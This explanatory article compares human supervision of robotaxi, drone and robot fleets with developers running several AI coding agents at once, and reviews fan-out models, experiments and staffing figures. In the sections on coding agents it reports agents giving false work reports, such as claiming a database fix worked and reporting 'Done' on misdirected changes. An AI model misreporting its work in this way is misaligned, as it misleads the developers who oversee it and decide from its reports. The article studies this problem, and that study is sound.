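# Supervising many AI agents: which lessons from vehicle and drone fleets transfer

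## What is being compared when agents are set beside vehicle fleets?

In fleet supervision, one person or a shared staff oversees many machines that mostly run on their own. Robotaxi companies work this way, and armed forces have tried it with groups of drones. Software developers now do something similar with AI agents. They start several at once, give each a task, and check on them later. Engineers and psychologists have studied the supervision of vehicles, aircraft and power stations for decades, and they know a fair amount about span, the number of machines or agents one person oversees at the same time. There is much less research on span for people who run AI agents. Some of the older findings probably carry over, but which ones depends on what the two kinds of supervisor have to do.

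### From operator to supervisor

Researchers call the human side of this work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a US National Research Council committee's workshop, describes it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. The name comes from the workplace, where a boss gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. The more capable the staff, the less the boss has to get involved. With a computer in place of the staff, the description fits the operation of a power station, a spacecraft or an undersea vehicle, and even an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses the button that reopens the doors.

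The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: she plans, instructs the computer, monitors it and makes small adjustments, intervenes when the automatic control cannot handle the situation, and learns something that improves the next plan. Small adjustments may follow each other closely, but a lesson can take a long time to affect the plan. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the human's part as intermittent and as more thinking than steering. They also point out that nobody can follow everything in such a system, so the supervisor depends on the machine to pick out what matters, present it in a form she can understand, and alert her to failures.

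A driver cannot leave the car she is steering, but a supervisor whose machine needs her only now and then can take on a second, and perhaps a tenth. The 1984 report describes one supervisor and her computer "fanning out" to many lower-level control systems. Later researchers used the term fan-out for an estimate of how many machines one person can supervise. They divided the time a machine works usefully on its own by the time a person must spend on it whenever it needs attention.

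Robotaxi companies went further by not assigning particular people to particular vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, keeps a pool of remote assistants, with about 70 on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A car sends a request, an assistant answers it, and the car decides whether to use the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not continuously watch a vehicle or set of vehicles, unlike an aircraft dispatcher, who follows a flight for its whole journey. Span in such a pool is therefore an average over the whole staff.

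An arrangement like this depends on exceptions, which are situations that a machine cannot handle and for which it requests a person's help. The industry uses "remote assistance" to mean the advice that the person sends back, while the vehicle keeps doing the driving throughout. A pool of assistants who see only exceptions can be small if exceptions are rare and quick to settle. The machines must also detect their exceptions, because by design nobody is watching the cars that have not requested help.

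### Agents, sessions and a developer's morning

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. The model produces an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of an action. Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Engineers can inspect an ordinary program's steps before it runs, but an agent's steps do not exist until someone has stated a goal, and they change with what the agent encounters. In Foster's account, a human supplies the goal and the oversight but does not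 direct each action, which is very nearly the 1984 definition of supervisory control.

A session is one running instance of an agent working on one task. A developer can open several, often in separate windows, and the same model may power all of them. Information from one session does not reach another unless somebody passes it on. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the term "parallel AI coding" for running several sessions at once. Most of the 14 experienced developers they interviewed ran two to four at a time.

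Take a developer who runs four on one morning. One session is to add a feature to a web page, one to fix a bug in the server, one to write missing tests, and one to make a data-import tool try again when a connection drops. Her work goes roughly like this:

1. She briefs each session. A good brief names the goal, the files that matter, any constraints, and how to tell whether the job has succeeded. She also gives each session its own copy of the code, usually a separate branch in the version-control system, so that two agents do not overwrite each other's edits.
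2. She waits, or more likely does something else. The agents read files, run commands and make changes without her. Waiting was the main reason why the developers in the interviews opened extra sessions in the first place.
3. She answers. The session on the import tool stops with a question (the example is from an invented walkthrough by Long and colleagues): once all the retries have failed, should the whole import fail, or should the tool skip that record and go on? She has to notice the question, remember what this session was about, decide, and type a reply.
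4. She reviews. The session on the web page has ended with a work report, which is the agent's own account of what it did and what it established. She reads it, looks at the changed code, perhaps tries out the page, and either accepts the result or sends the agent back with a correction.
5. She merges. The accepted changes go into the shared code, in most teams by way of a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it is merged. Then she gives the free session its next task, with a new brief.

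Most of this fits the five-step cycle. Briefing covers planning and instructing, and answering is a kind of intervention. Review fits less well. It is closest to monitoring, which means checking that automatic operation is satisfactory while the machine runs, but review begins after the machine has stopped. A supervisor of vehicles seldom needs a separate review step for an ordinary trip, because it is easy to see that a car has reached the right address. A change to a program, however, may look finished but contain an error that only shows when somebody uses it.

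Sheridan and Hennessy anticipated part of this problem. They wrote that an operator's trust depends on a system's performance and on its reports about that performance. An operator who does not trust the system may spend much extra time checking it, and past some point will prefer to do the task herself. They had warning lights and emergency subsystems in mind. An agent's report, unlike a warning light, is fluent prose about the agent's own success, and a developer with four sessions may read nothing else before she decides.

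### A blocked lane and a broken database

Two cases, taken step by step, show how differently trouble can reach a supervisor.

In an example from the robotaxi developer Motional, a robotaxi comes up behind a vehicle that is stuck in its path. It waits, and when the other vehicle does not move, it connects to a remote assistant. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, staff step in when a robotaxi stops and does not move off again. Often the software has several possible ways forward and no clear best choice, or the only way forward breaks a rule, such as the one against crossing a lane divider. The assistant draws a path around the obstacle. Before the car follows it, the software checks that the path does not, for example, go over a kerb, and that nobody has since stepped into the way. If somebody has, the car and the assistant look for another path. The whole exchange should take seconds,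 or perhaps a minute in a hard case.

Staff who assist a car can check its situation for themselves. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how they can view live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and compare it with a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. Many of the car's requests are narrow questions, such as which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer, and in the great majority of cases it finds the solution without help.

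A driverless vehicle that gets no answer to a request for help can still make a safe stop, such as pulling over at the roadside. The industry calls this a "minimal risk condition", a state that a machine can enter alone and in which waiting does little harm. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck whose request went unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, covering letter signed by Interiano, 2026). Waiting can still do some harm. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* describes how illegally parked cars held up two driverless Cruise cars on a street in Austin, Texas, in June 2023, causing a significant traffic delay even with remote assistance at work.

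The coding case comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and agents. A developer's program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to the routine that was supposed to create the tables by sending the database instructions in a language called SQL, and reported, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine only after he objected, and found that it threw away every block of SQL it received because each block began with a comment, a note meant for human readers.

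The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the effect was false. The session produced no request for help, so the failure was never flagged as an exception. The developer noticed it because he happened to run the program, and the agent found the cause only after he told it that something was wrong. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent reported "Done" on a pull request, but it had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the repository.

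A stop means something different for a robotaxi than for a coding session. When a robotaxi stands still in the road, staff can tell from the stop alone that it has a problem, even before they know what the problem is. A coding session stops both when it has finished and when it has wrongly reported that it has finished, and the two look alike on the developer's screen.

This pair of examples is deliberately simplified, and it makes the cars look better than they are. The robotaxi example relies on what companies have published about their own products. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on the industry, supports their account of when assistants step in but casts doubt on whether the cars reliably refuse bad advice. It cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong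 information from an assistant. A car can also misread a scene without registering any uncertainty, in which case it will not ask for help. Agents do ask questions, as the import tool example shows. Yang and colleagues chose cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the fault, so the database case illustrates one way agents fail but not how common that failure is.

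### What could break the comparison, and what could help it

Four differences between vehicles and agents could keep the older findings from carrying over. An agent may report a false success, claiming that its work is complete or correct when the record does not support the claim, so the supervisor sees a failure as finished work. Even when the report is accurate, the supervisor needs time to decide whether to accept the output, and for some kinds of work this may take nearly as long as doing the job. Agents can act on live systems faster than a person can read, which may leave no usable time between the first sign of harm and the point when nobody can stop or undo it. Finally, adding a robotaxi means buying another car, but starting another agent session costs almost nothing, so the price of the machines no longer keeps their number near what supervisors can handle.

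Other differences may work in the supervisor's favour. A coding session can wait for an answer without blocking traffic or delaying passengers. Its commands and their results are text, which a tool can save as they happen and a person can search afterwards. As long as each session works in its own branch, a bad change stays out of the shared code until somebody merges it, whereas a car's mistakes happen on the real street. A developer who dislikes a result can discard it and restart the task from the same point, or give the task to two sessions and compare the results. She can also ask the agent in plain words what it did, though its answer may be unreliable.

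These advantages apply mostly to agents that work on copies. An agent with access to a customer database, a payment account or an email system acts on things outside any branch, and Foster notes that such actions can be difficult or impossible to undo.

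## How is the number of machines one person can supervise worked out?

Suppose a supervisor needs one minute to set a pipe-inspection robot going on a new stretch of tunnel. The robot keeps moving during that minute, then works for another nine before it gets stuck or reaches the end of its instructions. She can spend those nine minutes on nine other robots of the same kind, one minute each, before the first needs her again. She can therefore keep ten robots busy, but if she took on an eleventh, one would always be standing still.

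Fan-out is the general form of this sum. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed the ratio:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

The pipe robot does useful work for ten minutes after an instruction (its activity time), and each visit takes one minute of a person's time (the interaction time).

Many later papers use neglect time, which is how long a machine can run while its supervisor ignores it, and give the formula as neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1. For the pipe robot that is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, again ten. The added one is the robot the supervisor is attending to, which counts as busy if it keeps working during the interaction. The two formulas agree only in that case. If the robot stood still while she instructed it, its activity time would be nine minutes, and dividing by the one-minute interaction would give a fan-out of nine.

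Olsen and Wood illustrate this overlap with two extremes. A car moves during nearly all the time its driver spends steering it and can run for almost no time without her, so the ratio is about one and she can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup but then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is very high.

The ratio can also be read as the share of a user's attention that goes into instructing one robot, which Olsen and Goodrich had measured in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. The pipe robot takes a tenth of its supervisor's attention, so ten of them take all of it.

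### What happens during an interaction

The minute in the example is a simplification. Olsen and Wood's working hypothesis is that interaction time has at least four parts:

1. Monitoring and selection. The supervisor looks over all the robots and decides which one needs her next.
2. Context switching. She recalls what that robot was trying to do and what has gone wrong.
3. Problem solving. She works out what it should do now.
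4. Command expression. She uses the mouse, keyboard or other controls to tell it.

Someone who works with a single program on a desktop computer mostly does only the last two. The first two arise with several machines and take longer as the number grows, because a larger team takes longer to look over and its robots get into more varied situations. Interaction time measured with one robot therefore underestimates the interaction time in a team of ten. If the pipe supervisor's minute stretched to ninety seconds as her team grew, her fan-out would be 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or seven.

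In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving the command takes only a small part of the time when there are several robots. Most of the supervisor's work is mental, so it can't be timed directly.

### Why neglect time promised too much

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time directly. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal, and recorded how long it ran before it arrived or stopped making progress. The results did not fit the fan-out equation. When they watched videotapes of people using the robots, they found that neglect times in actual use were consistently much shorter than the ones they had measured.

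They traced the error to three causes. People could see when a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it well before it got there. People also often did not trust the robot to deal with small obstacles, so they gave it short, easy goals instead of one distant one. Finally, the method did not measure how much the robot's working time overlapped with the time people spent attending to it. For example, a supervisor who does not trust a robot's estimate of the distance it has travelled may watch it all the way to make sure it stops in the right place. The robot is working independently during that time, but the supervisor cannot attend to anything else.

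Olsen and Wood then measured activity time instead, which was the time from a command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. This accounted for people intervening early. They also needed a way to tell whether a robot was making progress, which was easy in their mazes because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. They warn that progress is harder to judge in more intelligent robots, and that software cannot always detect when such a robot is stuck. A coding session may likewise run commands for an hour without making progress.

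Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each person far more robots than anyone could use and counting how many were active on average. One could instead add robots until the result stops improving, but each team size would need many runs with different people, which would take an unrealistic amount of time.

They could not measure interaction time, so they divided measured activity time by measured fan-out and called the result "interaction effort". They used it only to compare designs, not as a time in seconds. It also gave them an indirect test of the equation. If people use the same controls for three kinds of robot, interaction effort should stay the same while activity time and fan-out change. This test is weaker than measuring interaction time independently, because it can show that the ratio behaves consistently but not that it equals the time people spent interacting.

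### Eighteen robots in a maze

Users searched a simulated maze with robots until the robots had touched every target. They dragged a small square to where they wanted a robot to go, and could see only the parts of the maze that a robot had already visited. The three kinds of robot had the same controls but handled obstacles differently. A "simple" robot went straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer, but dead ends trapped it. A "plan" robot detected everything within a certain radius and worked out a path, so it avoided small dead ends.

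The first participants were students paid for their time, and they did not always try very hard. Olsen and Wood then organised races for groups of eight people, with cash prizes for the top three. In the first contest, each person ran eight races with 18 robots and ten targets, in mazes with 35% obstacle density. The second contest was the same, but with 22% density. The third was back at 35%, but with a display of 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

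In each cell below, the first figure is mean fan-out and the figure in brackets is interaction effort.

| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 (3.06) | 1.84 (2.88) | 1.12 (4.48) |
| Bounce | 2.94 (2.77) | 3.36 (3.38) | 2.47 (3.47) |
| Plan | 5.11 (2.88) | 9.09 (2.69) | 3.97 (3.63) |

In the first contest, fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11 as the robots became better at finding their way. Activity time rose by nearly the same factor, from 4.36 to 14.42 (Olsen and Wood give no unit), and interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robots. This is what the equation predicts. With fewer obstacles, the fan-out of the plan robots rose to 9.09, although neither the robots nor the controls had changed. The simple robots gained far less, 0.38 of a robot on average. A span measured in one setting therefore cannot be quoted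 as a property of the machine.

The small display raised interaction effort by 46% for the simple robots, 25% for the bounce robots and 26% for the plan robots. Poorer controls therefore reduced the number of robots one person could use, even though the robots were just as capable. Interaction effort in this contest should have been equal for all three types, but it was clearly higher for the simple ones. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that people with a fan-out barely above one were no longer supervising a team. They spent nearly all their time sending commands to one robot and did very little planning.

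A fourth contest varied the robots' speed. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so its activity time falls even though its software is the same. As the bounce robots' speed rose fivefold, from 3 to 15, their fan-out fell at each step, from 4.44 to 3.11, 1.97, 1.82 and finally 1.62. The number of robots one person kept moving therefore fell by almost two thirds. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so people could not keep even one of them going all the time.

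The faster robots probably still covered more ground in total, since speed multiplied by the number of robots in motion comes to about 13 for the slowest bounce robots and 24 for the fastest. Fan-out measures only how many machines a person keeps busy, so a manager who cares about output has to look at speed as well. Interaction effort also fell in this contest, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood read this as support for their four parts of interaction effort, because a person with fewer robots in motion has less to monitor and fewer contexts to recall.

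All of this comes from simulations in which robots never crashed. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and so leave them alone for shorter periods.

### Time lost to waiting

The pipe supervisor's ten robots need her at ten different moments, spaced exactly a minute apart. Real robots do not get stuck on schedule. Two may stop together, or one may stop without her noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this lost time to the formula:

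fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here is the sum of time in the queue, when a vehicle needs attention but the supervisor is busy with another, and time lost through poor awareness, when she does not realise the vehicle needs attention. The vehicle also waits while she thinks about its problem and sends her answer, but Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time.

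Suppose that each time a pipe robot stops, it waits an average of 15 seconds for its supervisor to finish with another robot and 45 seconds more because she has not noticed it. This minute of waiting lowers her fan-out from 10 to 9 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1, or 5.5. Two minutes of waiting would lower it to 4. In all three cases, the robots are equally capable and she solves their problems equally fast.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waits of this kind with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew by themselves, but the supervisor had to change their plans when the situation changed and, in most versions, order each one to arm and fire. Everybody did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Four versions of the software gave different amounts of help:

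- a plain table of times and targets;
- a graphical timeline with the same information;
- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, interaction took 81.5 seconds, queues took 35 seconds, and delays from poor awareness took 264 seconds. Poor awareness accounted for 63% of all delay in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. People forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The smallest loss came with automatic firing, which should have kept queues short, but people using it still missed things.

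The version with suggestions did badly. When its users had nothing urgent to do, they kept trying to perfect the schedule for upcoming busy periods and failed to notice drones that needed immediate attention. Under heavy load, they were not really in control of their four drones.

Only three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell say that this limits how far the results generalise. They also counted time as lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the person was doing nothing on the screen, so someone silently thinking about that drone may have counted as unaware.

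The formula is also rough because it counts a minute a vehicle waits in the queue as a minute of the supervisor's time, though she spends that minute working on another vehicle. Waiting time also depends on the number of drones, so a wait measured with four may not hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles one person could actually control.

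### Who waits for whom

Researchers divide fan-out models into two kinds. In some, the machine can wait until the person has time for it. In others, the person must be available whenever the machine needs attention.

The pipe robot can wait for its supervisor, because stopping in the tunnel only loses some working time. The simulated drones often could not wait, because each had to reach its target within a set period, and a supervisor who came too late could not make up for it. She could ask for a delay, but the chance of approval fell to zero as the deadline approached.

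Average workload is a poor guide to how many machines one person can supervise if the machines cannot wait. Suppose the pipe supervisor has five robots, and each takes up a tenth of her time at random moments. She is busy only half the time, but when one robot needs her, there is roughly a one in three chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that she is already busy with at least one of the other four. With ten robots, the chance is about 61%. Robots that can stop safely would only be delayed, but if a robot would crash without an immediate answer, even five is far too many.

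When machines can wait for help, the order in which a person serves them matters. Sycara and Lewis's *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* describes experiments with simulated rescue robots that signalled when they were in trouble. The signals improved people's performance, but a display that showed only the oldest request worked less well than one that showed them all, even though every fault took equally long to repair. In a second experiment, where repair times varied, a display that put the quickest repair first did better than the oldest-first display on three measures, though two of the differences fell just short of statistical significance. People using the quickest-first display also missed fewer victims than those who saw every request.

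Simulations give similar results. In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when their supervisor first helped those that could return to working alone soonest. The order also changed the largest team that one person could manage. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), the simulated robots used software that could decide not to join the queue for the supervisor's help, which reduced the team's total idle time by up to 68% compared with a queue that every robot joined and the supervisor served in order of arrival.

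### What the person thinks the robot can do

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula's denominator. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can run by itself with how long the supervisor thinks it can. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

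A supervisor gets less work done if she underestimates or overestimates how long a robot can run alone. The pipe robot, for example, can run for nine minutes. A supervisor who believes it can manage only four will return after four, and by the old formula she can then look after five robots. A supervisor with ten robots who believes each can manage fifteen minutes will leave each idle for six minutes in every sixteen, so on average only about six will be working.

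This explains what Olsen and Wood saw on their videotapes. They had measured the robots' ability with a stopwatch, but the people in the recordings acted on their own view of that ability. In a study with human participants, Perkins and colleagues found that their model was more accurate than the two most common older models, which overestimated fan-out as predicted. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a different test environment. It also showed that the new model stays within a fixed limit once it is calibrated for measurement error, whereas the older models have no upper bound.

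Perkins's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, develops the bounded model over three experiments. He concludes that the number of robots one person can supervise rises when the robots' abilities fit well with how people distribute their attention, and that more autonomy alone is not enough. On this account, making a robot more capable does not raise that number until its supervisor learns that she can leave it alone for longer. The evidence comes from one research group and has not been independently tested.

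### Load that grows faster than the team

All these formulas assume that the robots work independently, so each adds its own demand. Sycara and Lewis point out that this is only one of three possibilities. They borrow the notation computer scientists use for how an algorithm's running time grows with input size.

Some commands take the same effort however many robots there are. A person who draws a search area on a map can send five robots or fifty with one action, so interaction time per robot does not limit the size of the team. But the person has less control. The robots have to coordinate among themselves, and because designers fix their behaviour in advance, it is difficult to make them do anything else. Perkins extended his model to commands for whole groups and found the same kind of trade-off. Group commands are necessary for very large teams, but they leave the person less able to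 see and direct individual robots.

When robots work separately, the supervisor's workload grows in proportion to the number of robots. This happens, for example, when the person sets a route for each robot or checks the possible victims each one finds. Fan-out describes such work well, and in this case an employer can handle more robots just by adding supervisors.

The supervisor's workload grows faster than the number of robots when the robots depend on each other. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the supervisor has to move the other to straighten it, then return to the first. Sycara and Lewis judge this kind of control extremely difficult even for small teams. A developer's parallel coding sessions are probably like independent robots when their tasks are unrelated, and more like the robots pushing the box when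 two sessions change code that both rely on.

### Is full capacity the right target?

Fan-out is a maximum, so the pipe supervisor has no free time when she runs ten robots. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Under a 70% limit, she should supervise seven robots.

Performance also starts to decline before the limit. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) had people run an entire search task with robot teams of different sizes. The total result improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve. With every increase in team size, workload rose and each robot contributed less. Sycara and Lewis report the same gradual decline in other studies, rather than the sudden drop that the original idea of a threshold would suggest.

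Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, asked whether a person with spare time might achieve more than one who is fully occupied. They had 48 people search for hidden explosives with simulated robots, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. When only bombs were hidden, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, and people in pairs kept 2.19 each. When mines were added, making the task harder, people in pairs reported 36% less mental activity than people working alone and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander.

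Whetten and colleagues take this as a sign that fan-out can fall without a loss in performance, but the data are ambiguous. A pair found about 30 mines between them and a person alone found 28, so the second person added very little. The researchers attribute this to the easily found mines running out. The experiment cannot separate the effect of each person having fewer robots from the effect of having little left to find.

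Their stronger argument comes from a computer simulation. Each simulated robot ran alone for 90% of the time and needed attention for 10%, the same proportions as the pipe robot, so fan-out was ten. A robot's performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and declined steadily afterwards. An operator with ten robots could return to each only when its performance had fallen to the minimum. Total performance was highest with five robots, when she could return to each one sooner and half her capacity was free. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating.

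Whetten and colleagues say that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their modelling assumptions. The benefit comes from robots whose performance declines gradually, because an early visit raises it again. A robot that either works or has stopped, like the simple ones in the mazes, gains nothing from an early visit. For those robots, the reasons to keep spare capacity are to avoid missed problems and to limit queues, which grow steeply as a supervisor approaches full load.

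## What lets a small staff serve thousands of robotaxis or a hundred drones?

In Olsen and Wood's mazes, the highest average fan-out was about nine robots, and some officers in Cummings and Mitchell's study struggled with four simulated drones. But Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants serve 3,000 cars, and in a US military exercise one commander directed a mixed group of about a hundred drones and ground robots. Both work partly because each machine needs very little from any one person. They also depend on other staff who aren't counted in these ratios.

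### What 43 cars per assistant means

Waymo has about 43 cars per assistant. The number in service per assistant must be lower, because the 3,000 cars include some that are charging or being cleaned or repaired. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. Assuming a robotaxi averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic, about 1,600 cars are moving at once on average. That is about 23 per assistant, with more at rush hour and fewer overnight.

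The 70 assistants do not all do the same job either. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software sends each request only to an available assistant certified for that type of task. A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing. Far fewer than 70 people may therefore be available for a difficult request. Waymo also employs mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, and describes the assistants as a relatively small portion of the people who support the fleet.

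### How often do the cars need help?

The ratio of vehicles to staff depends on how often cars request help, how long each answer takes, and how much spare time the company allows its staff. Waymo wrote in its letter that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", but gave no request rate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their vehicles request help, and all of them withheld the figure. Waymo called it a trade secret. May Mobility said that its rate changes continually and that comparisons between companies could mislead.

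Waymo also argues that the raw number of requests does not matter, since the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair point about how well the car drives, but a request still takes up staff time whenever an assistant opens it, even if the car turns out not to need the answer.

Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on the request rate. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time, which is an assumption, the staff could handle at most about 1.4 million requests a week, working without pause. Spread across four million miles a week, that is at most one request every 2.8 miles, or 3.5 per ride.

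The table repeats this calculation for other session lengths. The last column assumes that assistants are busy 70% of the time, the level above which performance suffered in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

| Assumed time per request | Most requests a week | Fewest miles between requests | Fewest miles if staff are 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.2 million | 0.9 | 1.4 |
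| 30 seconds | 1.4 million | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 minute | 710,000 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 2 minutes | 350,000 | 11 | 16 |

The cars may need help far less often than this. If each car requested help only once every 300 miles, 30-second sessions would fill 111 hours a week, and the assistants would be busy less than 1% of the time. The ratio of cars to assistants would still be 43 to 1, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its assistants are close to their limit or mostly waiting.

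Some of the time staff spend waiting is probably deliberate. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, and if one of its four centres fails, the others take over its work. Both practices require more people than the average load would.

The companies say their cars are improving. Waymo's letter says requests per mile have fallen "materially" over time. Motional's letter says unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. But Motional doesn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the drop shows that its cars got better at one kind of problem, not that they request less help overall.

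Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### WeRide, Pony.ai and Tesla

WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in an earnings call that it had 40 vehicles per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, reports this from a newsletter's account of the call, which also gives 20 vehicles per operator for Pony.ai, another Chinese company. The companies have a reason to make these second-hand figures look good, because more cars per operator means a lower cost per car, and the magazine notes that nobody yet runs a robotaxi business at a profit.

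The rise from 10 to 40 may mean that WeRide's cars need help less often, that operators answer faster, or that the company has cut operators' spare time. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three vehicles. Even a very small fleet needs somebody on duty, and cars in a new city may meet more situations they cannot handle. As in the mazes, the number of machines per person depends on the place as well as the machine. *Elektroniktidningen* also cautions about comparing WeRide with Waymo, because they drive in different places and their services differ in many details.

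Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Its letter to the senator lists assistance centres in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, but gives no headcount, so nobody can work out the ratio of cars to operators. Operators work through a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them to it. They can send short commands, such as moving the car slightly forwards or back. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves, but they can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less and cannot go faster than 10. An operator cannot help other cars while driving one.

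Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

Remote driving also needs a faster connection than remote advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Both are short compared with the seconds an assistant needs to look and reply. Markey's office objects that nobody has established how much delay is safe for advice, and notes that May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds.

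### One commander and a hundred vehicles

From 2017, the US military research agency DARPA paid teams to develop swarms of drones and ground robots for use in towns, under a programme called OFFSET. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the commanders of one team's swarm during the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 drones and ground robots.

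The vehicles searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and intelligence, and then tried to find and secure an important target. On the main days of the study, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander controlled in the same way. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles.

The commander gave most orders to groups of vehicles. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander could start a phase with a single action. The commander could also pick a building and order the swarm to survey it. Software then chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each planned its own route. A drone flew back to the launch area by itself when it finished its task or when a simulated enemy put it out of action. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise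 a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

The commanders wore a chest sensor that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded their speech. An algorithm estimated their workload from this data every five seconds, with 60 or more out of 100 counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

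The overloads had several causes, and the number of vehicles was seldom enough to explain them:

- On the day of an official visit, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and many blocked each other's way. Commanders normally waited for vehicles to sort this out themselves, but with visitors watching, this one stepped in early with extra orders. The first 35 minutes, during the visit, produced 70 of that shift's 127 overload estimates.
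- Later in the same shift, the commander spent more than three and a half minutes in overload while working out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.
- Choosing vehicles by hand was hard work. The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same task. He or she had to pick out the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones.
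- The longest overload came while the radio network was failing. The team had test-flown two real drones and was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander's orders were not going through.

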